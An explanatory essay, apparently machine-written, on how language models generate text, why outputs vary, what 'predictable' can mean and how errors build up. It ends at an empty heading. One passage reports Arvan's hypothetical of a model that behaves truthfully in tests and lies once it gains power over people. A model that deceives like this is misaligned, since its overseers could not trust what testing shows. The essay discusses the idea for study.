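# Does Next-Token Prediction Make Language Models Unpredictable?

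## How language models produce text, and four meanings of "predictable"

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Companies build products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini around these networks. Developers begin by showing the network an enormous amount of text and repeatedly adjusting it to give higher probability to whatever actually comes next. People commonly draw one of two opposite conclusions from this training: that a system that only predicts the next word has no goals and cannot act against us, or that such a system might do anything.

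### Two arguments from one premise

The no-goals argument runs as follows:

1. Developers train a language model only to predict the next word.
2. A system with only that training estimates which words are likely and does nothing else, so it has no beliefs, desires or intentions.
3. Only something with goals of its own can act against people.
4. So a language model cannot act against people.

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. TechTalks' *Does artificial intelligence threaten human extinction?* (2023) included the reply that it was "ludicrous" to see such a risk in a model that predicts the next word. The argument continues in a China Daily opinion piece (2026), which complains that "doomers" don't seem to understand how language models work, since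 these models learn from sequences of words.

Walid Saba gives the most careful version in *How Did Scientists Succumb to Aunt Edna?*. He argues that anything that sets out to cause harm needs a plan with subgoals, and that the planner must know it has achieved one subgoal before moving to the next. To know this, it has to know what is now true that was not true before. Saba holds that language models cannot tell truth from falsehood, and so could not get past the first step of any plan.

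Premise 1 is a factual claim about how developers make the systems people use, and the record contradicts it, as we will see. Premise 2 depends on whether a simple training objective limits what a network can come to compute. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports the claim that it does, along with the reply that complicated instrumental objectives can emerge from simpler ones. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) treats a predictor without hidden agency as something to design for, and defends this on stated assumptions against a list of objections. That would be unnecessary if the training objective were enough to rule out agency. The section on whether a system trained to predict text can have goals discusses this question.

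Premise 3 concerns whether harm requires a goal. In *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of 'Radical Intentionalists'*, Salvaggio (2026) thinks the AI industry is far too quick to attribute intentions to its models, yet grants that a machine whose text opens applications or runs code has acted in the world, with or without intent. Saba would class such cases as mere damage, like that done by hurricanes and misused knives. That distinction is fair, but it supports a much weaker conclusion than Saba's claim that language models on their own are harmless.

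The no-guarantee argument also has four steps:

1. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and software picks one at random according to those probabilities.
2. So the same input can lead to different outputs, some acceptable and some not.
3. Nobody can guarantee the behaviour of a system whose output varies on the same input.
4. So nothing guarantees what a language model will do.

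*AI Hallucination Cases*, a message on a system-safety mailing list, uses the example of car controls to ask how anyone could guarantee safety if the same input sometimes leads to a safe action and sometimes to an unsafe one. An article in ACM Queue makes the more cautious claim that a model's "probabilistic nature" limits its ability to follow its instructions in every instance. Premise 1 raises the question of whether the random choice is part of the model or a setting that an operator can change. Premise 2 doesn't specify how much the outputs differ, or whether they differ in wording or in what the system does. The argument depends mainly on premise 3 and on what "guarantee" means.

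The philosopher Marcus Arvan reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*. He compares two rules a model might have learned: always be truthful with people, or be truthful only until a set date, when the model gains power over people, and lie from then on. A model would behave the same under either rule in every test before that date. Because infinitely many such rules fit any finite set of tests, Arvan concludes that no testing can show which one a model has learned. The argument doesn't depend on randomness or next-token prediction, so it would also apply to a model that always gave the same answer to the same question.

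### From scores to words

A language model does not read words directly. Software first cuts the text into *tokens*, each of which is a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or some other short fragment, out of a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. The model then assigns a probability to a whole text by way of its tokens, one at a time. For a text of tokens $w_1, \dots, w_T$,

$$P(w_1, \dots, w_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}).$$

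The probability of "the kettle boiled" is the probability of opening with "the", times the probability of "kettle" after "the", times the probability of "boiled" after "the kettle". This is the chain rule of probability, which holds for any distribution over texts. It is useful here because there are far too many possible texts to list. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, calculates that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows roughly $10^{470}$ texts of a hundred tokens. Yet a hundred next-token distributions, about five million numbers, are enough to give the probability of any one of them.

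Training needs a measure of how badly the model is doing, and the standard one is the *cross-entropy loss*:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}).$$

The loss at each position is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.67 gives a loss of 0.41, and a probability of 0.09 gives a loss of 2.41. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, Melanie Mitchell describes the exercise as giving the network a sequence of text with the last word missing. After each batch of exercises, an algorithm slightly changes the network's parameters, its billions of adjustable numbers, in the direction that lowers the loss.

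Two features of this loss matter for both arguments. First, if "boiling" follows "the kettle is" in two thirds of cases, the average loss is lowest when the model gives "boiling" a probability of two thirds. The best possible predictor therefore matches the distribution of human usage instead of putting all its probability on the most common word. Second, no term in the loss refers to the world outside the text, so high probability, as Aboulalaâ puts it, means typical and not correct.

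The network's raw output at each step is a list of scores, one for every token in the vocabulary. A formula with the name *softmax* turns scores $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Here $T$ is the *temperature*, not the number of tokens as before. A low temperature sharpens the distribution and a high one flattens it. For example, a vocabulary of only three tokens might have scores 2, 1 and 0 after "the kettle is". At temperature 1, the exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, and dividing each by the sum gives the probabilities. At temperature 0.5, the scores double to 4, 2 and 0 before the same calculation.

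| Next token | Score | Probability at temperature 1 | Probability at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| boiling | 2 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| on | 1 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| empty | 0 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

Once the network has assigned a probability to each token, the software has to pick one. In *sampling*, it picks at random according to those probabilities. Aboulalaâ compares this to throwing a dart at a line cut into pieces, each as long as the probability of its token. *Greedy decoding* always picks the most probable token. With both methods, the software then appends the chosen token to the text and runs the network again on the longer input. This loop is called *autoregressive generation*.

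Small chances of picking a token other than the top choice add up quickly in such a loop. If every step of a ten-token reply had the probabilities in the table, the reply made of ten top choices would appear less than 2 per cent of the time at temperature 1, and about a quarter of the time at temperature 0.5. It would be the most likely single reply, but most runs would produce a different one.

The randomness enters when a token is sampled, and an operator can avoid it by always choosing the highest-scoring token. The training objective does not specify how to pick a token, and the network's scores are fixed for a given text and given parameters. (In commercial services the scores can shift slightly for numerical reasons, which the next section covers.) Even sampling is repeatable in principle. As *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains, computers draw their "random" numbers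 from a deterministic procedure that gives the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. Premise 1 of the no-guarantee argument therefore describes a common way of running language models, but it does not apply to a strictly greedy system.

The choice of temperature matters, though. Hydari and Iqbal give a toy example of a customer-service system in which the next token determines whether the software looks up an order, escalates the case, asks a question or denies the request. With the scores held fixed, the chance of a denial is about 0.1 per cent at temperature 0.5 and about 8 per cent at temperature 2. Users have less control over temperature than they once did. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google set a default of 1 for developers who call their models from other software, according to Aboulalaâ, and several leading models now reject any other value.

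### What developers do after prediction training

A network that has had only the training described so far is a *base model*. Hardly anyone uses one. For *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (The Argument, 2026), Kelsey Piper installed GPT-2, a base model OpenAI released in 2019, on a laptop to show readers what one is like. Piper typed "who was the president in 1880", and GPT-2 continued "and the first president ever to resign under fire in his final year". The history is invented, but the style suits a political textbook, and in ordinary prose a fragment like Piper's does tend to lead into more about the person. When Piper added "answer in iambic pentameter", GPT-2 treated the instruction as more text to continue and produced a story about a Mrs. Taylor and her old documents. Given the same request, a present-day assistant wrote a poem that began with Rutherford B. Hayes,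 the correct answer. The verse scanned badly, but the assistant had clearly tried to do what Piper asked.

*Post-training* usually starts with instruction tuning, in which developers train the base model further on examples of requests and good responses. During the reinforcement learning that follows, the model produces replies, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated replies more likely. The ratings may come from people's preferences or, for mathematics and code, from a check that the answer works. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, stresses that these stages change the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a separate filter.

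A small calculation shows how far post-training can move a model. In a standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers look for the model that earns a high reward $r$ without straying too far from the model they started with, and a number $\beta$ sets the price of straying. The ideal solution, which Aboulalaâ sets out, gives each reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ a probability proportional to

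$$\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose the starting model gives three whole replies the probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the raters reward only the last one, with 3 points, and $\beta$ is 1. Multiplying 0.09 by $e^3$, which is about 20, and rescaling so that the total is 1 gives new probabilities of 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67, so the last reply goes from appearing about one time in eleven to about two times in three.

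The phrase "trained only to predict the next word" is thus true of base models but false of the assistants people talk to. It is also false of *agents*, which are assistants that use software tools to carry out tasks. Piper calls the phrase "highbrow misinformation", a claim that experts will endorse but that leaves readers knowing less than before.

A reader unimpressed by the essay commented that all language models are next-token predictors at every stage of production. The reader wrote that fine-tuning shifts the distribution of predictions, hidden instructions shift it further, and almost all the information was already in the base model.

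Each of them is partly right. The reader is right about the form of the output. With or without post-training, the network returns a distribution over tokens, software picks one, and the process repeats. Reinforcement learning changes the probabilities in that distribution, and it also changes what they mean. In a base model, 0.67 is an estimate of how often a token follows in text of that sort. After reinforcement learning, it is no longer an estimate of anything in particular, just the value that resulted from training the model to make well-rated replies more likely. "Predictor" is therefore still a good name for the output format, but it poorly describes what the developers selected for. Lin takes much the same view, that the label is accurate about the mechanism but misleading as a full account. Scott Alexander's essay on Astral Codex Ten makes a related point about levels of description,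 which belongs with the question of goals.

It is harder to say which stage of training produces the model's intelligence. Piper credits the later stages with almost all of it, while the reader credits the base model. Comparing against GPT-2 can't show who is right, because GPT-2 is tiny by present standards, as Piper admits, and a much larger base model would make fewer glaring mistakes about 1880. Larger base models will even answer questions if the preceding text looks like a quiz with its answers filled in. Piper's comparison shows only that a model without post-training handles a request as more text to continue.

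People use a language model as part of a *deployed system*, which includes the model and its instructions, tools, memory, permissions and any checks around it. Lin cites GeneGPT, a system that connected an OpenAI model to public genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions, while language models without such tools scored between 0 and 0.44. The network in GeneGPT was still predicting tokens, and some of them were database queries.

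The same arrangement undercuts a step in Saba's argument. Saba wrote about a "passive" model that has no way to find out whether a subgoal is complete. When an agent issues a command, the software runs it and includes the result in the next input. If the command created a file, the next command can depend on that result, even if it's debatable whether the model *knows* the file exists.

### Four things "predictable" can mean

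Both arguments are about what one can expect from a language model, and the word "predictable" covers at least four different expectations.

*Repeatability* means that the same input gives the same output. A pocket calculator, for example, gives 391 every time you enter 17 × 23.

*Statistical predictability* means that somebody knows how often each kind of outcome occurs for a stated range of inputs. A motor insurer cannot tell which of its customers will crash this year, but it can estimate quite accurately how many will. The range matters because crash rates for drivers in Ohio are little help in estimating those for drivers in Delhi.

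*Foreseeability from training* means that we can infer what a system will do in new situations from how it was trained. A guide dog that learned to stop at kerbs will also stop at them in a town it has never visited, and its owner relies on this without testing the dog there first.

*Case-by-case predictability* means that a user, or the system itself, can tell in advance which particular cases will fail. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates this with six imaginary systems for driving cars, all with the same expected score of 62.5 per cent. That average doesn't show when each system will fail. If a car fails whenever it snows, its owner can leave it in the garage on those days, but a car that fails just as often with no detectable pattern is dangerous on every trip.

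Researchers disagree about which of these meanings should be called "predictability". *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses "consistency" for repeatable behaviour and keeps "predictability" for failures whose character is well known, as in aviation, where certifiers set a target probability for each class of hazard. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) calls a system predictable if it is correct when it is confident, which is a case-by-case notion. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) separates predictability from reliability because a failure can itself be predictable. In legal writing, *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) finds unpredictability in "frozen" systems too, although people often blame it on systems that keep learning while in use.

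A system can be predictable in one of the four senses but not in another. A fair die is unrepeatable, since two throws made as nearly alike as a hand can manage may give a four and then a one. But 6,000 throws will give about 1,000 sixes, and a count outside the range 900 to 1,100 would be good evidence that something was wrong with the die. Casinos rely on these stable frequencies, but knowing them doesn't help anyone predict the next throw, so the die is statistically predictable but not predictable case by case.

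A process can be perfectly repeatable and fully understood even though no one can foresee its output. One example is the program that supplies a computer's random numbers. It produces the same sequence every time from a given seed, but programmers design it so that the sequence looks random. Someone who has read every line of the code still cannot say what the thousandth number will be without doing the computation.

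A language model can combine these properties in much the same way. With greedy decoding on carefully controlled hardware, a model might give the same wrong answer to a question a thousand times. Its output would be repeatable, but that would not help anyone who did not know the answer was wrong. Another model might word its reply differently on every run but get the substance right every time.

This makes premise 3 of the no-guarantee argument look much weaker, because the die example shows that a lack of repeatability does not imply a lack of any assurance. An engineer working with a system that might act unsafely needs a trustworthy figure for how often it does so, or a way to catch the bad cases, and neither requires identical output. *Non-Determinism Doesn't Matter* (sklar.rocks, 2026) recounts how a programmer who used to think varying output a severe limitation of AI coding tools dropped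 the objection after noticing that the result has to be exact but the route to it does not. That reasoning holds where somebody can check the result. It is less reassuring where the output is an irreversible action, and there the frequency of unsafe actions matters a great deal.

None of this undermines Arvan's argument, because it concerns foreseeability, which doesn't depend on the temperature setting. The no-goals argument also concerns foreseeability. Its defenders infer from the training objective alone that a language model will never act against anyone, even in situations nobody has tried. That is a very strong forecast, and Arvan holds that no forecast of this kind is possible, even with tests. At most one side can be right, and which is nearer the truth depends on how much of a model's behaviour we can predict from its training.

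## Why the same prompt can give different outputs

A chatbot asked the same question twice will usually give two different replies. Most of the difference comes from sampling, which the no-guarantee argument depends on, but replies still vary when an operator turns sampling off.

### The network and the draw

Once training has fixed its parameters, the network only does ordinary arithmetic: it multiplies, adds and rescales numbers. Some training methods disable parts of the network at random, but developers normally switch this off when people start using the model. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. The network computes this route from its input and doesn't choose it at random. The same text therefore gives the same scores, provided the hardware does the arithmetic in the same way.

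A fixed seed also repeats the random draws, and Hydari and Iqbal show that this is enough to make a whole reply repeatable. At the first step, two copies of a model with the same parameters, prompt, settings and seed compute the same probabilities. Their random-number generators also produce the same number, so both copies pick the same token. After each copy adds that token to its text, the texts are still identical and the generators are still in step, so the same reasoning applies to every later token. Readers can try this with a short script that runs two copies of GPT-2 on an ordinary processor at temperature 0.8.

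A system can therefore sample at every step and still produce exactly the same output, but the condition about hardware is harder to meet than it looks.

### Why replies differ at temperature 0

Setting the temperature to 0 means greedy decoding, so every run should give the same reply. On most commercial services it doesn't.

Computers store most numbers to a limited number of significant digits, so they may round the result of an addition, and a total can then depend on the order of the additions. For example, a computer that keeps three digits would round 1,230 + 4 to 1,230, and adding another 4 would give 1,230 again. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 1,230 + 8 = 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. Real hardware keeps more digits, but a large network does billions of additions for every token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the American AI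 company Thinking Machines Lab, includes a program that repeatedly shuffles and adds eight numbers whose exact sum is zero. The program produces 102 different totals, all close to zero.

Graphics processors (GPUs) do thousands of calculations at once, and some GPU programs add the results in whatever order they finish, so the total can vary by chance. This is a popular explanation for why the order changes between two runs of one prompt, but Thinking Machines Lab showed that it is mostly wrong, because running a language model normally involves none of these programs. The lab also multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each time.

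The order of the additions depends on how many requests the server is handling. Servers group requests from different users into a *batch* because this makes much better use of the chip. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a GPU has to add four numbers, a, b, c and d, for one request. If the request is alone, the software splits the sum between two processing units to avoid leaving part of the chip idle. One unit computes a + b, the other computes c + d, and the software adds the two results. If three more requests arrive, there is enough work to give each unit whole rows of numbers, so a single unit computes a + b + c + d from left to right. Both methods are valid, but they can round differently.

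The size of the batch depends on how many other people are using the service. Your answer therefore depends slightly on their traffic, even though none of their text enters yours. The server as a whole is deterministic, since the same requests in the same batches would give the same results, but users can't see or control the rest of the batch.

Rounding differences are usually far too small to change a word. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran each prompt 50 times alongside other requests, using four models and four types of GPU. They recorded the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at every step. About 90 per cent of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01 per cent, and only about 1 per cent varied by as much as 5 per cent. The variation grew with batch size but hardly differed between models, or between small and large versions of the same model.

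The large movements occurred where several tokens had substantial probabilities, and softmax explains why. With only two candidate tokens, a small change $\delta$ in the gap between their scores changes the probability $p$ of the first by about

$$\Delta p \approx p(1-p)\,\delta.$$

If $\delta$ is 0.02, a probability of 0.5 moves by 0.005, but a probability of 0.99 moves by only 0.0002. At temperature 0, even the larger shift has no effect unless it changes which token is most probable, so replies diverge where the top tokens are nearly tied. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and". The next token is "eggs" with a probability of 0.500 or "butter" with 0.499. A shift of a thousandth puts "butter" ahead, and the model then continues with a different recipe.

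Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, at temperature 0, to Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba. The replies, each 1,000 tokens long, came in 80 different versions, and the most common version appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City".

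The researchers then switched to *batch-invariant kernels*. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on a GPU, and a batch-invariant one adds numbers in the same order regardless of the number of requests. With these kernels, all 1,000 replies were identical.

That second result is strong evidence for the explanation, because changing the arithmetic removed all the variation while the model, prompt and temperature stayed the same. The figure of 80 replies is easier to misuse because it comes from one prompt and one model. Those replies first differed in how they described Feynman's birthplace, and both descriptions were true.

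Other differences between runs matter more because they change the result. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes two runs of a smaller Qwen model on a programming task at temperature 0. Their first 93 tokens of reasoning were identical, but they then took different approaches and ended with opposite outcomes. Using temperature 0 only delayed the median first difference between runs from token 9 to token 32. Joshi and colleagues cite earlier work in which accuracy on the same test questions differed by double-digit percentages between temperature-0 runs.

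### What identical replies cost

Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they can't rearrange the work to suit the load. In Thinking Machines Lab's speed test, a small model took 26 seconds to write 1,000 short replies with ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one. SGLang's developers, whose program is widely used for serving models, adopted the idea the same month. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34 per cent for SGLang, compared with 61.5 per cent for Thinking Machines Lab's improved version.

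A busy server can lose more speed, because a single user's request for repeatable output forces the whole batch onto the slower, batch-invariant kernels. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that this cut the server's throughput by 56 per cent, and Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74 per cent. Their alternative keeps the fast kernels and fills empty places in the batch with dummy tokens, so that the batch size is always 256. On three large models, its throughput was between 15 and 324 per cent higher than that of batch-invariant kernels. The method suits jobs with many simultaneous requests. With only one active user, the server spends nearly all its computation on dummy tokens, and the method is slower than batch-invariant kernels.

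The slowdown from batch invariance has kept shrinking. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese model, describes batch-invariant kernels throughout the system with "minimal performance overhead". *Detent* (2026), published in November, reports batch-invariant serving at close to normal speed for SGLang and its main open-source rival, vLLM.

Whether these modes make results exactly repeatable depends on the model. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* page distinguishes models its developers have validated from others that "may also work". *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared scores bit by bit while varying the batch and the other ways a server can divide up its work, such as cutting a long prompt into chunks or reusing stored results from an earlier request. With Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's batch-invariant mode passed every comparison. With Google's Gemma 3 4B, the repeatable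 modes of both vLLM and SGLang showed mismatches in every category. Mismatched scores don't necessarily change the text, but they mean identical text is no longer guaranteed.

Qin and colleagues wrote their own serving software, which passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. They also gave a computer-checked proof that, under stated assumptions, the way the software schedules and stores work cannot affect the scores. The software currently runs on a single GPU and is slower than the ordinary modes of vLLM and SGLang.

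People who run their own models can get repeatable output if they accept some loss of speed and check that their model supports it. Customers of a commercial service depend on the provider for repeatability. Joshi and colleagues note that OpenAI has let customers set a seed but promised only "mostly consistent" results, and that a provider may replace a model without changing its name.

### One token in a customer-service agent

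A different token often changes only the wording of a chat reply, but in an agent it can be a different command. Hydari and Iqbal's customer-service system, for example, has to resolve a refund dispute. At temperature 1, its next token starts an order lookup with probability 0.637 and an escalation with probability 0.202.

Suppose the software draws 0.50. This is below 0.637, so the agent looks up order A173. The order record becomes part of the model's next input, and the agent can then check whether the customer qualifies for a refund. If the software draws 0.70 instead, the agent escalates the case as a refund dispute, and the model may never receive the order record. One draw could therefore determine whether the customer is refunded at once or left waiting.

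A fixed seed would give the same draw both times. It would not hold the rest of the system still. Hydari and Iqbal sort the sources of variation into six layers:

| Layer | What can differ between runs | Can a seed fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The token that the software draws | Yes, if the model, input, settings and arithmetic are the same |
| Serving | The probabilities, because of batch size, numerical precision or a new model version | No, but people who run their own model can control much of this |
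| Context | The documents, memories, instructions and tool list in the model's input | No, but an operator can save the input and replay it |
| Parsing | How the software reads the output, including retries, time limits and safety checks | No, though matching software versions and timing may help |
| Tools | What databases, websites and people send back | No, but recorded responses can replace live ones in a test |
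| Business outcome | Whether the customer gets a refund, and from whom | No, because it depends on all the other layers |

The layers also interact, so rounding can change the output even when the seed reproduces the same draw. If rounding on a busy server lowers the probability of a lookup from 0.637 to 0.636 and the draw is 0.6365, the agent will escalate the case instead of looking up the order.

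The operator wants some of this variation. If a parcel arrived overnight, an agent that gives the same answer as yesterday is wrong. A better test is whether the agent would respond the same way to the same facts, and checking this requires a record of those facts. This is why Hydari and Iqbal recommend logging the input, tool results and retries along with the final answer.

### The case for keeping variation

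Joshi and colleagues think the push for deterministic output is a mistake and call variability "the heart of artificial cognition". They argue that a language model gives a distribution over possible replies, and that a service hides the rest if it always returns the same reply to a prompt.

The researchers' best evidence is that running each prompt once with greedy decoding made models look safer than they were, because rare harmful replies appeared only when they drew many samples and varied the prompts. Greedy decoding also undermined methods that sample several chains of reasoning and vote on the answer, since voting among identical chains adds nothing.

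This is a good argument against relying on greedy decoding, especially in safety tests, but a much weaker one against batch-invariant kernels, which the paper also criticises. Those kernels fix the token probabilities but still allow random sampling. SGLang's repeatable mode accepts a separate seed for each request, so a tester can draw 1,000 varied replies from 1,000 seeds, find one that contains dangerous instructions, and reproduce it exactly for the engineers fixing the problem.

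Rounding noise is not worth defending either, because it depends on how busy the server is and is therefore a poor guide to how uncertain the model's answer is. Joshi and colleagues accept this themselves. They would prefer the frequencies of different outcomes to stay stable across seeds, hardware and batches. This is a form of statistical predictability, and repeatable arithmetic makes it easier to achieve.

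Exact arithmetic is also useful in reinforcement learning, where one program typically generates the replies and another calculates how to adjust the model. If the two programs compute slightly different probabilities for the same reply, the adjustments are based on the wrong probabilities. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, rewards collapsed partway through training when the researchers left this mismatch uncorrected. Training ran smoothly when the two programs matched bit for bit, although a standard statistical correction also prevented the collapse.

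### What repeatability leaves open

Some people see repeatability as a foundation for trust. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, points out that nobody can audit a trillion-parameter model by reading it, and proposes that outsiders should be able to rebuild an AI system from its declared code, data and settings and get exactly the same result. This would be valuable because an auditor could confirm that a company's model came from what the company disclosed, though it wouldn't show whether the model gives good advice.

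Some models repeatedly give the same wrong answer to a large share of questions. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked open models each multiple-choice question ten times and counted an answer as consistent if it came up at least nine times. At temperature 0.3, Mixtral 8x7B, an older model, was consistent on 99 per cent of general-knowledge questions. It was consistently wrong on 29 per cent of the questions.

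A small DeepSeek model showed the reverse pattern. At temperature 1 it answered only 34 per cent of the questions consistently, but its score averaged 46.5 per cent across the ten runs, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. Much as with the die, one could forecast the total very well but not most of the individual answers.

Repeatability also applies only when the input is exactly the same. "What is the capital of Australia?" and "Which city is Australia's capital?" consist of different tokens, so the network does a different calculation for each. Deterministic arithmetic ensures that each question gets the same answer every time, but not that the two answers agree.

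Researchers call this *prompt sensitivity*, and early measurements found large effects. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which changing only spacing, capital letters and separators shifted accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. More recent results are milder but mixed. *Brittlebench* (March 2026) found that changes which preserved a prompt's meaning lowered average performance by up to about 21 per cent, and that leading models were sensitive in much the same way as smaller ones.

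However, *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) found that leading models scored between 97 and 99 per cent on the American law-school admission test whether they were given no extra instructions, an expert persona or a strict answer format. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the report on a small open model, compared three models on prompts that differed in wording, detail and layout. On each of three tests, the standard deviation of a model's average score across prompts was under two percentage points.

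A system's average accuracy can stay the same while its individual answers change. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four systems that answer questions about pathology slides. When the researchers reworded the questions, they detected no change in accuracy, but between 8 and 23 per cent of the answers changed. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) used a Gemini model to label 1,000 work tasks as exposed to automation or not. With three reworded versions of the instructions, the labels matched the originals 84 to 89 per cent of the time. Most disagreements on the finer scale of exposure were between neighbouring levels.

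Very high scores limit how many answers can change in this way. If a model scores 97 per cent with each of two prompts, its answers can differ on at most 6 per cent of the questions. The law-school result is therefore reassuring for questions of that kind, but we can infer little from it about tasks on which models are wrong a fifth of the time.

For a company that deals with the public, rewording may be a bigger problem than temperature. Pinhanez and colleagues note that in many countries, giving customers different answers to identical questions can count as deception or discrimination. With batch-invariant kernels, two customers who type exactly the same words could get the same answer, but most customers with the same question will phrase it differently.

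## Whether errors build up as a model writes

An autoregressive model generates each token from the text so far, including any mistakes it has already made. In a 2023 talk, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called such models "doomed" for this reason. If LeCun was right, a long enough output would almost certainly go wrong, which would make the no-guarantee argument much stronger.

### LeCun's formula

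Suppose each token has a probability $e$ of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. If these errors are independent and nothing later repairs them, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

$$(1-e)^n.$$

If $e$ is 1 per cent, this probability halves about every 69 tokens. It is 37 per cent for 100 tokens and about 0.004 per cent for 1,000 tokens, which fill less than two pages of English. Better training lowers $e$, but halving $e$ only doubles the length a model can write at a given success rate. An even chance of getting every token right requires an error rate of 0.07 per cent for 1,000 tokens and 0.0007 per cent for 100,000.

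*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives a hopeful reading of the same formula. Raising the accuracy of each step from 99 to 99.9 per cent would barely change a model's score on a test of short questions, but it would lengthen the longest task the model has an even chance of completing from 69 steps to 693.

### Three assumptions

In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) accepts the algebra but questions three assumptions behind it: that the error rate is the same at every position, that errors are independent, and that the model never recovers from an error.

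The first two assumptions fail together if some tasks are much harder than others. Suppose a model has an error rate of 0.01 per cent per token on half of its tasks and 2 per cent on the other half. The average is still about 1 per cent. But over 1,000 tokens, the model completes 90 per cent of the easy tasks without an error and practically none of the hard ones. Its overall success rate is 45 per cent, about ten thousand times what the formula predicts.

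Real results partly fit this pattern. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, runs each of its software tasks several times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The formula also depends on what counts as an error. Two different replies can both be true, like those about Feynman's birthplace. Majumdar (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, allows for this in a theory that otherwise supports LeCun. In this theory, a paraphrase is not an error. Errors begin only when the text takes on a meaning that rules out the right answer, and each error then makes the next more likely. Majumdar expects errors in code to stay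 fairly local, while a bad line in a poem can spoil the whole poem.

Majumdar claims that failure becomes nearly certain as the output gets longer, provided the error rate at each step is *at most* some number $\epsilon$. That can't be right as written, because a model that never makes an error also meets the condition. The condition should be that the error rate is *at least* $\epsilon$. The two sides disagree about whether real systems have such a minimum error rate.

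### A model that can recover

The third assumption matters most. Miranda's alternative is a chain with two states, on track and off track, in which a system can move both ways. Suppose a system that is on track has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong at each step, and one that is off track has a 20 per cent chance of recovering. If $g_t$ is the probability of being on track after $t$ steps, then

$$g_{t+1} = 0.99\,g_t + 0.20\,(1-g_t).$$

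The probability stops changing when as many runs recover as go wrong, which happens when $0.01\,g = 0.20\,(1-g)$. This gives $g = 0.20/0.21$, or about 95 per cent.

| Steps | Chance of no error at all | Chance of being on track at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 96% |
| 100 | 37% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 95% |

Both columns describe the same runs. Over 1,000 steps, the system goes off track nine or ten times on average, so a flawless run is extremely rare. But the system is just as likely to be on track after 1,000 steps as after 100. That likelihood depends on how the chance of going off track compares with the chance of recovery. If the chance of recovery were also only 1 per cent, the system would be on track half the time.

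The right-hand column applies when only the final result matters, as when a programmer asks for working code and doesn't mind if the agent's first three attempts failed their tests. It doesn't apply to an agent that sends payments or deletes records, because some of its errors are permanent. If each step has a 0.01 per cent chance of doing something irreversible, LeCun's formula applies with that smaller $e$. The agent gets through 1,000 steps without such an error 90 per cent of the time, and through 10,000 steps 37 per cent of the time.

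Recovery is easiest when something outside the model can detect the error. Miranda's example is Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs and rejects any invalid step, so the system can go back and try again. Such checks can greatly reduce the number of attempts a model needs. At an error rate of 1 per cent per token, a model would need about 23,000 attempts on average to write 1,000 correct tokens in one go. If a checker could approve the text in blocks of 100 tokens, the model would need an average of fewer than three attempts per block, or about 27 short attempts in total. This works only if the checker can detect an error when it checks the block containing it.

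### Learning to recover

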